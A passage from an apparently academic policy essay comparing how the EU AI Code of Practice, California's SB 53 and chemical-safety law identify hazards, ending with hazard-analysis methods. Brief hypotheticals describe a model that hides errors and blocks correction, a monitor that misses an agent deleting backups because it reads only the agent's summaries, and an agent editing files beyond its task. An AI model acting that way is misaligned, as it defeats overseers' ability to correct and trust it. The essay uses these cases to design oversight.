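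The Safety and Security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, supplies one. Providers can sign the code or comply with the Act in another way. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the legal benefit of signing as a presumption that a company following the code conforms to the Act. However, the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

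Gardhouse and colleagues divide the search for risks into two tracks. In one, the provider has to identify the risks itself. The other consists of four risks that every signatory must assess.

On the open track, the provider first lists the potentially systemic risks that its model could pose. It works from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the chapter's examples, which include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, harm to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The provider must also take account of outside research, serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models. Suggested ways of gathering information include searching incident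 databases, interviewing experts and consulting communities that a model may affect.

The provider then analyses each candidate's nature and sources. Its nature includes how fast the harm could happen, whether it could set off other harms and whether anybody could reverse it. The chapter lists 37 possible sources but allows for others. Fourteen are capabilities, such as operating autonomously or using software tools. Ten are tendencies, such as hallucination and unreliable performance. The other 13 concern the model's setting, such as how many people use it and how easily somebody could remove its safeguards.

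Finally, the provider decides which candidates are systemic risks. It need not take the others any further.

The fixed track removes that decision for four "specified systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks** include accidents as well as attacks.
- **Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence** covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks that a model makes possible, including by lowering the barriers for human attackers.
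- **Harmful manipulation** means using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The first three overlap with California's routes, but the European versions are wider. Under the European rules, a provider must consider human hackers who use its model, and it cannot dismiss a risk just because fewer than 50 people would die. California's rules have no equivalent for manipulation.

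Once a provider has identified a risk on either track, it must develop scenarios for how the harm could happen. A provider assessing cyber offence might describe one scenario in which a gang uses the model to attack water companies and another in which an employee misuses it to break into a bank's network. The chapter lets the provider decide the number of scenarios and their level of detail, as long as both are appropriate. It also calls for a "state of the art" assessment, so a single vague scenario would be hard to defend for a serious risk.

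The provider must then test the model for each risk it has already identified, partly with open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. A provider testing for cyber offence might come across an unrelated danger, which it could then consider when it next lists risks. But this part of the code does not require it to test for a candidate risk it has ruled out. An early draft went further and asked for exploratory work to find new risks as well as study known ones.

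Providers also set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, though the code prescribes much of the process. For the four specified risks, they must define measurable levels based largely on what the model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. For other risks, they may use different criteria if such levels would be unsuitable. They must justify the criteria, leave a safety margin and hold back a model whose risks they do not find acceptable.

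### Which risks count as systemic

A risk found through the open track counts as systemic only if it meets the definition in Article 3(65) of the Act. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, the series of companies that build on a model and use the results.

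The hardest word to interpret is "specific". On a strict reading, it covers only risks that less advanced models do not pose, while a looser reading also includes risks that advanced capabilities make considerably worse. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, doubt that large-scale discrimination or systematic hallucination would qualify, because the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. Ordinary models can also discriminate and make things up, and their mistakes can still do a lot of damage if thousands of organisations rely on the same model.

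The code offers some support for the looser reading. One of its secondary characteristics of a systemic risk is that the risk "increases with model capabilities", which does not require the risk to be absent from weaker models. The code also includes harmful manipulation among its four specified risks, although a weaker model can write propaganda too. But the legal definition is open to interpretation, and a provider that preferred a short list could make a reasonable case for the strict reading.

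Theodoros Karathanasis also criticises the definition's unclear and redundant terms, such as "high-impact" next to "significant impact", and asks in the paper's title whether providers will exploit the ambiguity (abstract in Chair AI Regulation, *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP for GPAI models*). Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it. Some of this uncertainty comes with flexibility, because a definition precise enough to settle every case in advance would be much closer to a closed list.

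Hacker and colleagues think the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, even though it uses a list. It names four categories of systemic risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to civic debate and elections, and harm to minors and people's well-being. The AI Act relies on an abstract definition. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform cannot argue that harm to fundamental rights is the wrong kind of risk, because the legislature has already listed it. So a list of broad categories can require a wider search than an open definition with a demanding test attached. California's list is narrow mainly because each item is so detailed.

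The abstract test can also produce inconsistent results, because two providers with similar models can assess the same candidate risk in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. The AI Office stressed in an information box in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that "systemic risk" must mean the same for all providers, including those that do not sign the code. It suggested that the lists of risks might eventually belong in its own guidelines. That would make the results more consistent, but a public body would then name more of the risks.

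### How the European lists changed

The independent experts who chaired the drafting groups published three drafts before the final code, and the compulsory list became shorter during that process. The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automation of AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. It said providers "may" identify others, so a company could have considered only these six.

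The second draft listed five systemic risks, because it moved the automation of AI research into a wider item on loss of human oversight. It also added a second group, "additional risks for consideration", which included major accidents, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and other large-scale harm to rights or public health. Signatories would have committed to considering these when they looked for further systemic risks.

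The *Second Draft* explains how the main five risks were chosen. Besides the legal definition and features such as speed and irreversibility, the criteria were whether major international frameworks already recognised a risk, whether providers could assess it, and whether existing work had shown how. These are sensible conditions for a compulsory list, because there is little point in requiring tests that nobody knows how to design. They also limited the list to fairly well-known risks, leaving newer ones to be found in the open part of the process.

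The two groups drew immediate criticism. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* contrasted the risks that providers had to treat as systemic with those, such as threats to privacy, that they only had to consider. It also said that the item on manipulation left providers wide discretion to decide when election interference was serious enough. Torchio and Goodger's *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, reports the objection that ranking risks this way contradicted the AI Act, whose definition does not place harm to rights below harm to safety. It adds that the draft made large-scale discrimination optional. That is not quite right for the second draft, which still had large-scale illegal discrimination among its five compulsory risks, but the final text dropped it from the compulsory list.

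The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, weakened the language. The second group became "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks", and critics accused the drafters of putting corporate interests above human rights, according to Torchio and Goodger. Signatories committed to "selecting" systemic risks significant enough to deserve further assessment, but the preamble included a warning that a gap in the code would not relieve a provider of its responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

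Some critics had concerns other than the list being too short. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, comments on the third draft from a company that hosts openly shared AI models, repeated the company's earlier concerns about the risks the drafters had selected. The company welcomed regular updates to the code because they would let companies concentrate on more immediate risks, without trying to predict the technology years ahead. Torchio and Goodger report that some experts thought the code stretched the AI Act too far, that large companies opposed strict rules on risk, and that the US administration tried to influence the discussions. They also warn that an overly broad definition of systemic risk could burden developers and slow the release of even low-risk models.

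The final code keeps four compulsory risks and replaces the optional group with an open track, in which a provider must compile a list of candidate risks, draw on the examples and decide which candidates are systemic. The code drops the labels that drew objections, but it still treats the two groups differently. A provider can decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk but cannot decide that about cyber offence, and the four compulsory risks come with stricter rules on measuring how serious they are. Torchio and Goodger welcome the change, but these differences contradict their statement that the final version no longer distinguishes between systemic risks.

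The compulsory list shrank from six items to four, while the duty to look beyond it became firmer. Under the first draft, a provider could ignore any risk the drafters had not listed. Under the final code, it must at least put major accidents, mental health and discrimination through a process. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how honestly providers apply the test. Torchio and Goodger evidently do not want to rely entirely on that, since they recommend adding discrimination and other risks to rights to the compulsory list when the code is reviewed, in 2027 at the latest. The EU can revise the code's list without amending the AI Act, whereas California would have to amend its statute to change its list of harms.

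### Sixty deaths in a hospital

An invented case shows how much these differences matter. Several hospitals use a product, built on a frontier model, that recommends drug doses. After an update, the model miscalculates doses for patients with kidney disease. Nurses follow its recommendations, and 60 patients die. Nobody attacked the system or intended harm.

The number of deaths exceeds SB 53's threshold of 50. Deaths in several hospitals might not count as a single incident, but suppose a court traced them all to the update and ruled that they did. The risk would still not meet the law's definition of "catastrophic". The model did not help with a weapon or launch a cyberattack. A careless mistake by a human would be manslaughter at most, which is not one of the listed crimes. The model also did not evade anybody's control, since it did the job it was given, though badly. SB 53 therefore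 did not require the developer to look for the risk, even if engineers had seen similar errors in testing. After the deaths, families could still sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law.

Under the European code, the danger should at least appear on the developer's list of candidate risks. It threatens public health and safety, and the code gives major accidents as an example of such a risk. The code also lists hallucination, unreliable performance and the use of a model for unsuitable tasks as sources of risk. The developer would then apply the legal test, and could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities because weaker models, and even simple calculators, also produce wrong doses. An official could reply that hospitals trusted the model with this task only because it was so capable, and that one faulty update reached every hospital using it.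 Both positions are defensible, so the outcome depends heavily on who decides, and the developer decides first.

If a developer accepts a candidate risk, it must write scenarios, test the model and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. If it rejects the candidate, outsiders may find it hard to see why. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the developer to describe its identification process to the AI Office and justify the risks it identified, but does not expressly require a reason for each candidate it dropped. If a rejected risk later caused deaths, the developer would have to take the incident into account and could find it much harder to leave the risk out.

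The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which can include safety components of regulated products. Those rules fall mainly on the company that builds the hospital product. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

If a legislature applied a duty like section 3 of Britain's 1974 Act to AI developers, the developer would have to protect patients from the risks of its business so far as is reasonably practicable. Wrong doses are a familiar danger in hospitals, so it could hardly claim that they were unforeseeable. A prosecutor would have to prove that patients faced a material risk, but not that the law named the risk or that it came from an advanced capability. The developer would then have to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable, perhaps by showing that it had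 tested the update thoroughly and warned hospitals to check the doses.

Small changes to the story alter the answers under the two AI regimes but hardly affect the general duty. In each version below, 60 patients die, and a court would accept their deaths as a single incident.

| What happens | SB 53 | European code | British-style general duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model miscalculates doses | Outside the three routes | Candidate on the open track | Covered |
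| The model hides its errors and blocks the developer's attempts to correct it | Covered, as evading control | Compulsory, as loss of control | Covered |
| The model attacks the hospitals' drug pumps without human supervision | Covered, as a cyberattack | Compulsory, as cyber offence and perhaps loss of control | Covered |
| A criminal uses the model to attack the pumps and approves each step | Probably outside, because a human supervised the attack | Compulsory, as cyber offence | Covered, if the developer could reasonably have prevented it |

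The general duty covers all four versions because it begins with the people at risk. But it gives the developer much less guidance about what to test before release, so a company that wants to comply might reasonably ask for a list.

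## Who knows enough to name the hazards?

A developer can test a new model before anybody outside the company has used it. It has the training data, the results from earlier versions and the engineers who built them, and after release it can usually see what people do with the model. If its staff discover a new danger, the company can add it to its frontier AI framework within weeks, whereas a legislature may take years to amend a statute. That is the main argument for requiring developers to identify hazards, and it assumes that they know more about those hazards than a government could.

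### When companies are better placed than regulators

Coglianese and Lazer expect management-based regulation to work better than the alternatives when two conditions hold. First, the government would find it difficult or expensive to measure the result it wants. Otherwise, it could set a target for that result. Second, firms differ too much, from one another or from year to year, for the same prescribed measures to suit them all. If firms were alike and their technology stable, a regulator could work out the best equipment once and require everyone to install it.

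Frontier AI meets the first condition for the harms that worry legislators most. Catastrophes are rare, so a year without one does not show that a model was safe. A regulator can measure substitutes, such as how often a model refuses to help with a weapon, but those cover only the requests somebody thought to test.

It is less clear that frontier AI meets the second condition. Only a few companies build frontier models, and the models are broadly similar, so a regulator might be able to write one set of tests for all of them. But Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as uniform only if its technology is also stable, so frontier AI meets the condition mainly because it changes within months. That speed is a good reason not to fix tests and safeguards in a statute, but a weaker reason to leave the list of dangers to developers, because an expert agency with the right powers could also revise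 a list every few months.

The theory also relies on firms knowing their own operations better than others do. A meat plant, for example, has usually processed meat for years. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, give two reasons why AI developers are in a weaker position. First, people use general-purpose models in ways the designers cannot anticipate or test. Second, a model's working rules come from training rather than from a programmer, so even its designers find its behaviour hard to predict. A developer may therefore know little about its model, even if it knows more than anyone else.

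Finally, the government must be able to check the work. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm first decides whether to plan and then whether to carry out the plan. If both steps pay for themselves, the government need not require either. If a firm would not plan on its own but would profit from carrying out the plan, requiring it to plan is enough. Massachusetts relied on this in its law on toxic chemicals, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

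If the company would lose money on both steps, the regulator has to enforce both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case. It seems likely for catastrophic AI risks too, since most of the losses would fall on people outside the company. The regulator then needs enough expertise to judge whether a company's plan fits its data. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that American meat inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate plants' hazard plans. A government that makes companies identify hazards needs less knowledge than one that writes every rule, but it still needs a good deal.

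### Leashes instead of guardrails

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum apply this theory to AI as a whole. They compare prescriptive rules to roadside guardrails, which work only if somebody knows where the road goes. AI systems have too many uses, and change too quickly, for a regulator to map the roads in advance. They would instead have the law require companies to keep AI on a leash, so that it can move but only under supervision.

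A company might have to plan for the ways its system could fail, attack the system during training (a practice called red-teaming), and monitor it for problems after release. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the records of this work.

In one of their examples of how a prescriptive rule can go wrong, a regulator tries to prevent discrimination by forbidding developers to use data on race. A model could still infer race from something like a postal code, and the ban might stop developers from checking whether it had.

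Another example is a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a street at night. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not tell whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. The human monitor was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or auditor reviewing the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. This is speculation, but a legislator was unlikely to have written that particular hazard into a statute. Their suggestion also relies on an outsider to notice what the company missed.

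Their evidence that leashes work comes from other industries. They cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in states that required companies to plan for prevention, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to adopt hazard plans. These results are encouraging, but pollution and food poisoning happen often enough to be counted, and in both cases the law already specified what kind of harm companies should look for.

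Coglianese and Crum allow for some prescriptive rules, such as one requiring a chatbot to provide details of a crisis hotline if a user asks how to commit self-harm. They mainly object to rules that fix a system's design or the tests it must pass, and a statute that names mass poisoning as a harm does neither. Their argument is stronger for dangers that are still hidden or hard to define, because only somebody looking for those dangers can list them. They also mention a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue of over 1,000 AI risks. No statute could sensibly list them all, but many of those risks could lead to the same few harms.

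### The chemicals that were not on the list

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) provides an unusually well-documented test of the claim that lists go out of date. The Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents, studied reactive hazards, which arise when a chemical breaks down violently, a reaction produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it, or two substances that should stay apart come into contact.

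OSHA's 1992 rules listed 137 highly hazardous chemicals, but only 38 counted as highly reactive. OSHA took those 38 from a 1975 National Fire Protection Association table that scored 325 chemicals from 0 to 4 for instability, choosing the ones with a score of 3 or 4. The association had designed the scores for emergency crews. The scores measured how unstable a substance was by itself and mostly left out what it might do when hot, contaminated or mixed with something else.

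The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had its own rules to protect the public from chemical accidents, published a list of substances in 1994 but included none for their reactivity. It said it did not have enough technical information to decide which substances were reactive enough to list.

The Board's investigators searched more than 40 sources for uncontrolled reactions that happened in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. They counted only those that injured or killed people, did significant damage to property or the environment, or forced the public to evacuate or shelter. They left out incidents in transport, laboratories, mining and explosives factories. They found 167 incidents, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. They then checked whether the chemicals involved came under the two agencies' rules.

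| Did the rules cover the chemicals? | OSHA | EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 20% |
| No | 50% | 60% |
| Investigators could not tell | 20% | 20% |

Only about 10% of the incidents involved a chemical that scored 3 or 4. More than a third involved chemicals that the fire association had not scored, and another fifth involved chemicals that scored 0, meaning they were normally stable even in a fire.

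In 1999, a shift supervisor at a Michigan leather company mistook a delivery of sodium hydrosulfide for the chemical that usually arrived on the night shift, and directed the lorry driver to the wrong tank. The delivery reacted with the chemical in the tank and produced a poisonous gas that killed the driver. Neither chemical was on OSHA's list. In 1995, water got into a blender containing aluminium powder and sodium hydrosulfite at Napp Technologies in New Jersey, and the explosion and fire killed five workers. OSHA had not listed either ingredient because they scored only 1 and 2. The company that had ordered the mixture gave it a 3 in its own safety data sheet.

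Because the Board included incidents from before 1992, its figures show how much the lists would have covered, not how often the rules failed. The Board also warned that its data were only a sample and could not support conclusions about rates or trends. The study could not count accidents that the rules had prevented. If the rules worked well for listed chemicals, unlisted ones would make up a larger share of the remaining accidents. Even so, a list that left out the chemicals in at least half the incidents is hard to defend.

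Listing a chemical did not guarantee safety either. Hydroxylamine was on OSHA's list when it exploded at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania in 1999, killing five people. The company was making its first full-scale batch and had not properly evaluated the danger.

The study also gives reason to doubt that companies know their own hazards. More than 90% of the incidents involved hazards already described in publicly available literature. The investigators found information about causes for only 37 incidents, but more than 60% of those involved poor identification or evaluation of hazards, and only one involved a previously unknown hazard. Five of nine companies in a survey considered computer tools for identifying reactive hazards "not valuable". Even BP Amoco, part of a large and experienced group, did not understand the hazardous chemistry of a plastic it was making in Georgia, where three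 people died in 2001.

The Board concluded that lists of chemicals were an inadequate way to decide which reactive hazards the rules should cover. It asked OSHA to use objective criteria that would also cover dangerous combinations and process conditions. It also wanted every hazard analysis under the rules to examine reactive hazards explicitly, including how fast a reaction could produce heat or gas, and to draw on several sources of information. Under these recommendations, the law would name a broad type of hazard, and each company would have to find where it occurred in its own plant.

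OSHA's list determined which processes the rules covered, so its nearest equivalent in AI law is the computing threshold that determines which models are covered. OSHA's list missed so many hazards because a reaction often depends on a combination of substances and conditions. A statutory list of dangerous model capabilities could miss combinations too, because the danger from a model depends partly on the tools it can use and who has access to it.

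A list of outcomes would have done much better. The Board sorted the consequences of the 167 incidents into fires and explosions, releases of toxic gas, and spills of hazardous liquid. A rule that named only those consequences would have covered every incident. Legislators could have written it without knowing any of the chemistry, because those consequences were familiar long before 1980. The example suggests that a list of harms can last much longer than a list of their sources, although AI may cause less familiar harms.

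### From the first warnings to West, Texas

OSHA and EPA heard about the gap many times. After the Napp explosion, six trade unions asked OSHA for an emergency revision of its rules. Two industry associations, representing chemical and oil companies, replied in February 1996 that the changes would be expensive, particularly for small businesses, and bring little benefit. OSHA did not make the revision. In 1997 the two agencies' joint report on Napp recommended that they review their lists. OSHA put the subject on its agenda in May 2001 and took it off that December.

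The U.S. Chemical Safety Board unanimously approved its 18 recommendations in September 2002, according to its *Incident Data* (2003). EHS Today's *Reactive Hazards* (2003) reported that, a year later, neither agency had decided whether to adopt the recommendations addressed to it.

Lack of knowledge explains only part of this delay. In 2001, EPA still said it had no technically sound way to identify reactive substances. But the agencies had known since at least 1997 that their lists might be incomplete, and the industry objected mainly to the cost. A developer can revise its own framework without this delay, although it can remove a hazard as quickly as it can add one.

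On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders, and injured more than 200. For two decades, OSHA and the EPA had left ammonium nitrate off their lists for preventing major accidents, though OSHA had an older rule on how to store it. The danger was already well known. A cargo of ammonium nitrate had destroyed much of the port at Texas City in 1947, and the Robens Committee had complained in 1972 that Britain's special statutes on dangerous substances left it out. Nobody can be sure that listing it would have prevented the disaster in West, since the depot might have ignored the rules.

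### A general duty beside the list

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 required EPA to list hazardous substances. Congress also provided for gaps in that list by imposing a general duty on the owners and operators of fixed sites that handle extremely hazardous substances. They must use appropriate techniques to identify the hazards of an accidental release, design and maintain a safe facility, and limit the consequences of any release that still occurs.

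The duty covers more than the listed substances. According to a Senate report cited by the Chemical Safety Board, an unlisted substance could be "extremely hazardous" if a short exposure to it after a release could cause death, injury or property damage because of its toxicity, reactivity or similar properties. EPA can enforce the duty after an accident, and it can issue an order beforehand if it finds a possible imminent and substantial danger.

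Under EPA's general duty, a company cannot ignore a deadly chemical just because EPA has not listed it. But EPA rarely used the duty for reactive hazards, and by 2002 it had issued an order under it in only one such case. One difficulty was that industry had no agreed standards for managing reactive hazards, so EPA had little basis for arguing that a company should have done more. OSHA had an even harder task under its own general duty, because it had to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard.

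The Clean Air Act duty is in the statute, so EPA cannot remove it by rewriting its regulations. The duty was more than 20 years old when the depot in West exploded, and going by the Senate's explanation, it probably applied to ammonium nitrate. It therefore gave EPA a legal basis for acting on an unlisted hazard, but someone still had to notice the hazard and use the power.

### The case for naming harms in law

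Even a company that knew its hazards perfectly would have no special authority to decide which of them the public should tolerate. Hadfield, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, who works for the AI developer Anthropic, base much of their argument on this point. Current AI rules, including the EU's AI Act, mostly require companies to assess and manage their own risks, and Hadfield and Clark describe two problems with these rules.

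They call the first a technical deficit, meaning that the rules do not specify in technical detail what a system must do. Canada's toy safety rules, for instance, specify how fast a flame may spread along a doll's fabric held at a 45-degree angle. No AI rule is as precise about what makes a system "fair" or "robust". Governments hope that industry standards bodies will supply this detail, but the main international standard for managing AI requires a business to set objectives and assess impacts, and leaves the technical detail to the business.

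Even if those bodies supplied the detail, there would be a second problem, which Hadfield and Clark call a democratic deficit. Private bodies would be making choices that should be made through politics. The private institute in Philadelphia that wrote safety standards for steamboat boilers in 1836 didn't face this problem, because everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. But people disagree about what counts as unfair discrimination, and elsewhere in the economy they settle such questions through legislation, regulators and courts that are ultimately accountable to the public. For AI, an international standards document from 2021 instead gives engineers a set of statistical measures of bias. Most of the experts who write such standards work for the companies that will use them.

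Hadfield and Clark (2023), in an earlier version of *Regulatory Markets*, contrast the AI Act with Europe's laws on large online platforms. Those laws, for example, forbid some of the biggest platforms from ranking their own products above competitors'. Hadfield and Clark argue only that elected people decided what to forbid, not that they decided correctly. A company that writes its own frontier AI framework has even less of a public mandate than a standards committee.

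Their remedy is a market in regulation. The government would set the results it wants and license private regulators that could show they achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better methods. Clark's employer would presumably be among the customers. A private regulator might be reluctant to upset the companies that pay it, so much would depend on how well the government supervised the regulators. The government would also still have to state which results matter, so the proposal offers less help with dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

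The democratic argument applies more strongly to some harms than to others. Almost everybody agrees that AI should not help to kill thousands of people, so a developer does not need a vote in parliament before it guards against that. People agree much less about when persuasion becomes manipulation, or how to weigh errors that affect one group more than another. SB 53 therefore lists harms that few people dispute, and omits many of those that most need a political decision.

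Companies also lack some of the relevant knowledge. A developer can measure how well its model answers questions about viruses. To judge whether those answers would let a beginner start an epidemic, it also needs to know how hard the laboratory work is, what a beginner could buy and how quickly health officials would notice an outbreak. Governments keep much of what they know about nuclear weapons secret. Hadfield and Clark note that a 2023 presidential order required the US Department of Energy to develop tests of AI models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers. A later administration rescinded the order, but the reasons for using government expertise remain.

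The social effects of a model can be even harder for its developer to see. Coglianese and Crum recount the inquest into the death of a 14-year-old girl in London who had viewed material about suicide on several social media platforms. A child psychologist testified that some of it was so distressing that he slept badly for weeks. The companies knew how their algorithms chose the material, but it took someone with different training to explain what it might do to a child. A company can hire such experts, and a duty to identify hazards could require it to, but it may not know which ones it needs.

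Lists also give companies fair notice. A developer that must guard against "serious risks" may not find out until it is in court whether those include damage to users' mental health. Coglianese and Lazer see a related danger in vague planning rules. If a law requires "appropriate" procedures, as the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals does, neither the company nor the inspector may be sure what that means, and an inspector who is too friendly with the company can interpret the ambiguity in its favour. EPA's accident rules are more specific, naming eight subjects that a plant's operating procedures must cover, from start-up to inspecting equipment. But Coglianese and Lazer also point out that rules can become so specific that companies lose the freedom to adapt.

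A common list also makes it easier to compare companies. If every developer must report on biological weapons, readers can see which one tested its model more thoroughly. When developers choose which hazards to report, readers may not be able to tell whether a developer left one out because it found no danger or because it did not test for it.

A Chinese standard that Hadfield and Clark describe goes further and prescribes a test. Developers of generative AI must keep at least 500 questions that their model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In a sample of these questions, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The figures are easy to check and allow rough comparisons between models. Hadfield and Clark caution that nobody yet knows how the standard will affect the quality and cost of AI systems. A model could also pass the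 test while posing a danger that none of the questions cover.

### Which hazards exist and which harms count

Separating questions of fact from questions of value makes much of the disagreement easier to follow. Whether a model can help a beginner make a nerve agent, or whether it hides its mistakes from its developer, is a question of fact. People with access to the model and the right training can investigate it, but a legislature cannot settle it by voting. Whether the law should protect people from manipulation as well as from poison is a question of value. Engineers can explain how a model manipulates people, but their votes on whether the state should stop it should count no more than anyone else's.

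This distinction roughly matches two of the decisions in every safety law. Deciding which outcomes count as harms is mostly a value judgment, while working out how a model could lead to them is mostly a question of fact. A legislature can therefore use its mandate to list the harms and still require developers to look for the ways a model could lead to them.

SB 53 sets thresholds for deaths and property damage, and lists three routes by which AI could cause such harm. The thresholds are political judgements of the kind legislators exist to make. But the routes partly reflect a prediction about how AI will cause disasters, and legislators have no special ability to predict that.

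The European code has nearly the opposite weakness. It lets developers decide at first whether a hazard such as large-scale discrimination is "systemic". That depends partly on the technical question of what advanced models can do, and partly on how much discrimination matters.

Some decisions combine facts and value judgments so closely that no single group can make them well. Suppose a medical model would help thousands of patients but has a small chance of causing 60 deaths. The developer may have the best estimate of that chance, doctors know more about the benefits, and the public has a claim to decide whether the benefits justify the risk. Legislators also depend on developers for some of the facts, since they cannot debate a harm until someone tells them it is possible.

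## How complete can a search for hazards be?

A developer that sincerely wants to find every hazard of its new model, and will pay whatever the search costs, will probably still miss some. Engineers in older industries have systematic methods for finding hazards, but where researchers have measured the results, competent teams often overlooked between a tenth and a third of the hazards they could have found. A frontier model is harder to search than a refinery or a building site because nobody can list everything people will do with it.

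### Going through a system part by part

The chemical industry's standard method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The consulting engineer MacGregor describes the usual steps in *Results Matter*. A team of engineers and operators divides the plant into sections and agrees on what the first section should do. The team then looks for ways the section could deviate from this, such as a change in temperature or pressure, by applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each property of the process. For each deviation, it works out the possible causes, the harm that might follow and whether the existing safeguards are good enough. It then repeats the process for the other sections.

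For a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor, the team would use "no flow" to identify causes such as a failed pump or a valve that somebody closed by mistake, and then the result, an overheated reactor. For "less flow", they might identify a partly blocked filter, which an operator would find harder to notice. The guide words make the team consider dull or unlikely deviations that people would otherwise skip.

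A developer could apply the same method to a product built on a model. If an assistant can issue refunds, "more" could describe a refund above the permitted limit, and "no" could describe a message promising a refund that the assistant never issued. The method suits the underlying model less well, because it identifies hazards as departures from a design, and a general-purpose model has no single intended task. A model that accurately answers a question about nerve agents may be working as designed. Ziosi and colleagues similarly point out that engineers developed HAZOP and related methods for bounded, predictable systems, and that frontier models are neither bounded nor predictable.

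System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, concentrates on how people and machines control a system. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Next, they draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to each part of the system, and what information comes back. They then go through the commands and look for four kinds of unsafe control action:

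- nobody gives the command when the system needs it;
- somebody gives it when it is dangerous;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could come about.

An AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, might manage a company's databases while a monitoring program watches it and can pause it. The monitor might fail to pause the agent while it deletes the backups, perhaps because the monitor reads only the agent's summaries of its own work. It might also pause the agent halfway through moving customer records, leaving some in neither database. In the second accident, the agent and the monitor both do what their designers intended. STPA is good at finding accidents like this, in which no part breaks.

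STPA can therefore reveal weaknesses in how a frontier developer supervises a model. But the analysts can examine only the connections they have drawn. If an engineer gave the agent access to the payroll system and told nobody, that connection will be missing from the diagram and the analysis. A diagram also cannot show whether the model can write a new computer virus.

### Imagining how harm could happen

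In threat modelling, analysts imagine a possible attacker, decide what the attacker wants, list the steps needed to get it and consider how much an AI model would help with each one. For example, a criminal who wants a ransom from a hospital has to choose a target, steal a password, move through the network, disable the backups and lock the patient records. The analysts might conclude that the model would help little with choosing a target but would let a beginner carry out the later steps, which until now required an expert. They would then know what to test and where a safeguard would be most useful.

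Scenario analysis applies the same kind of reasoning to accidents and social effects, where there may be no attacker. Analysts can also work backwards from a harmful event using a fishbone diagram, which shows the event as the head of a fish and its possible causes as the bones. Ziosi and colleagues cite work by Koessler and Schuett, who found this method useful for frontier AI when there is a lot of uncertainty, but poorly suited to risks that arise from interactions, such as competition between companies. If two developers each shorten their testing because the other has done so, the diagram can't show their decisions as separate causes.

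Some researchers have begun to adapt these methods to general-purpose models. Ziosi and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues, in which analysts start from a taxonomy of a model's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its "affordances" (what its setting allows it to do), then trace paths from those features to harm. For example, a model that knows chemistry well may look fairly safe until the analysts consider that it can also order supplies online.

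Starting from the model's features helps because the analysts don't need to know its purpose. But they will still find only the paths to harm that someone on the team can imagine. A team without a banker could easily overlook a way to start a bank run.

### Testing the model and studying past incidents

Red-teamers test the system itself, whereas the methods described so far examine descriptions of it. In open-ended red-teaming, testers have no fixed list of questions. A tester might give the model a routine accounting task, notice that it altered a file the task didn't require it to change, and then vary the task to find out when that happens. This can reveal a capability or tendency that nobody had listed.

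Red-teaming also covers only a sample of possible uses. If a model gave dangerous answers in 3 of every 10,000 attempts, testers who made 10,000 attempts would have about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none. At that rate, ten million conversations would contain about 3,000 dangerous answers. This calculation optimistically assumes that the tests resemble real use, because testers do not know what millions of strangers will try.

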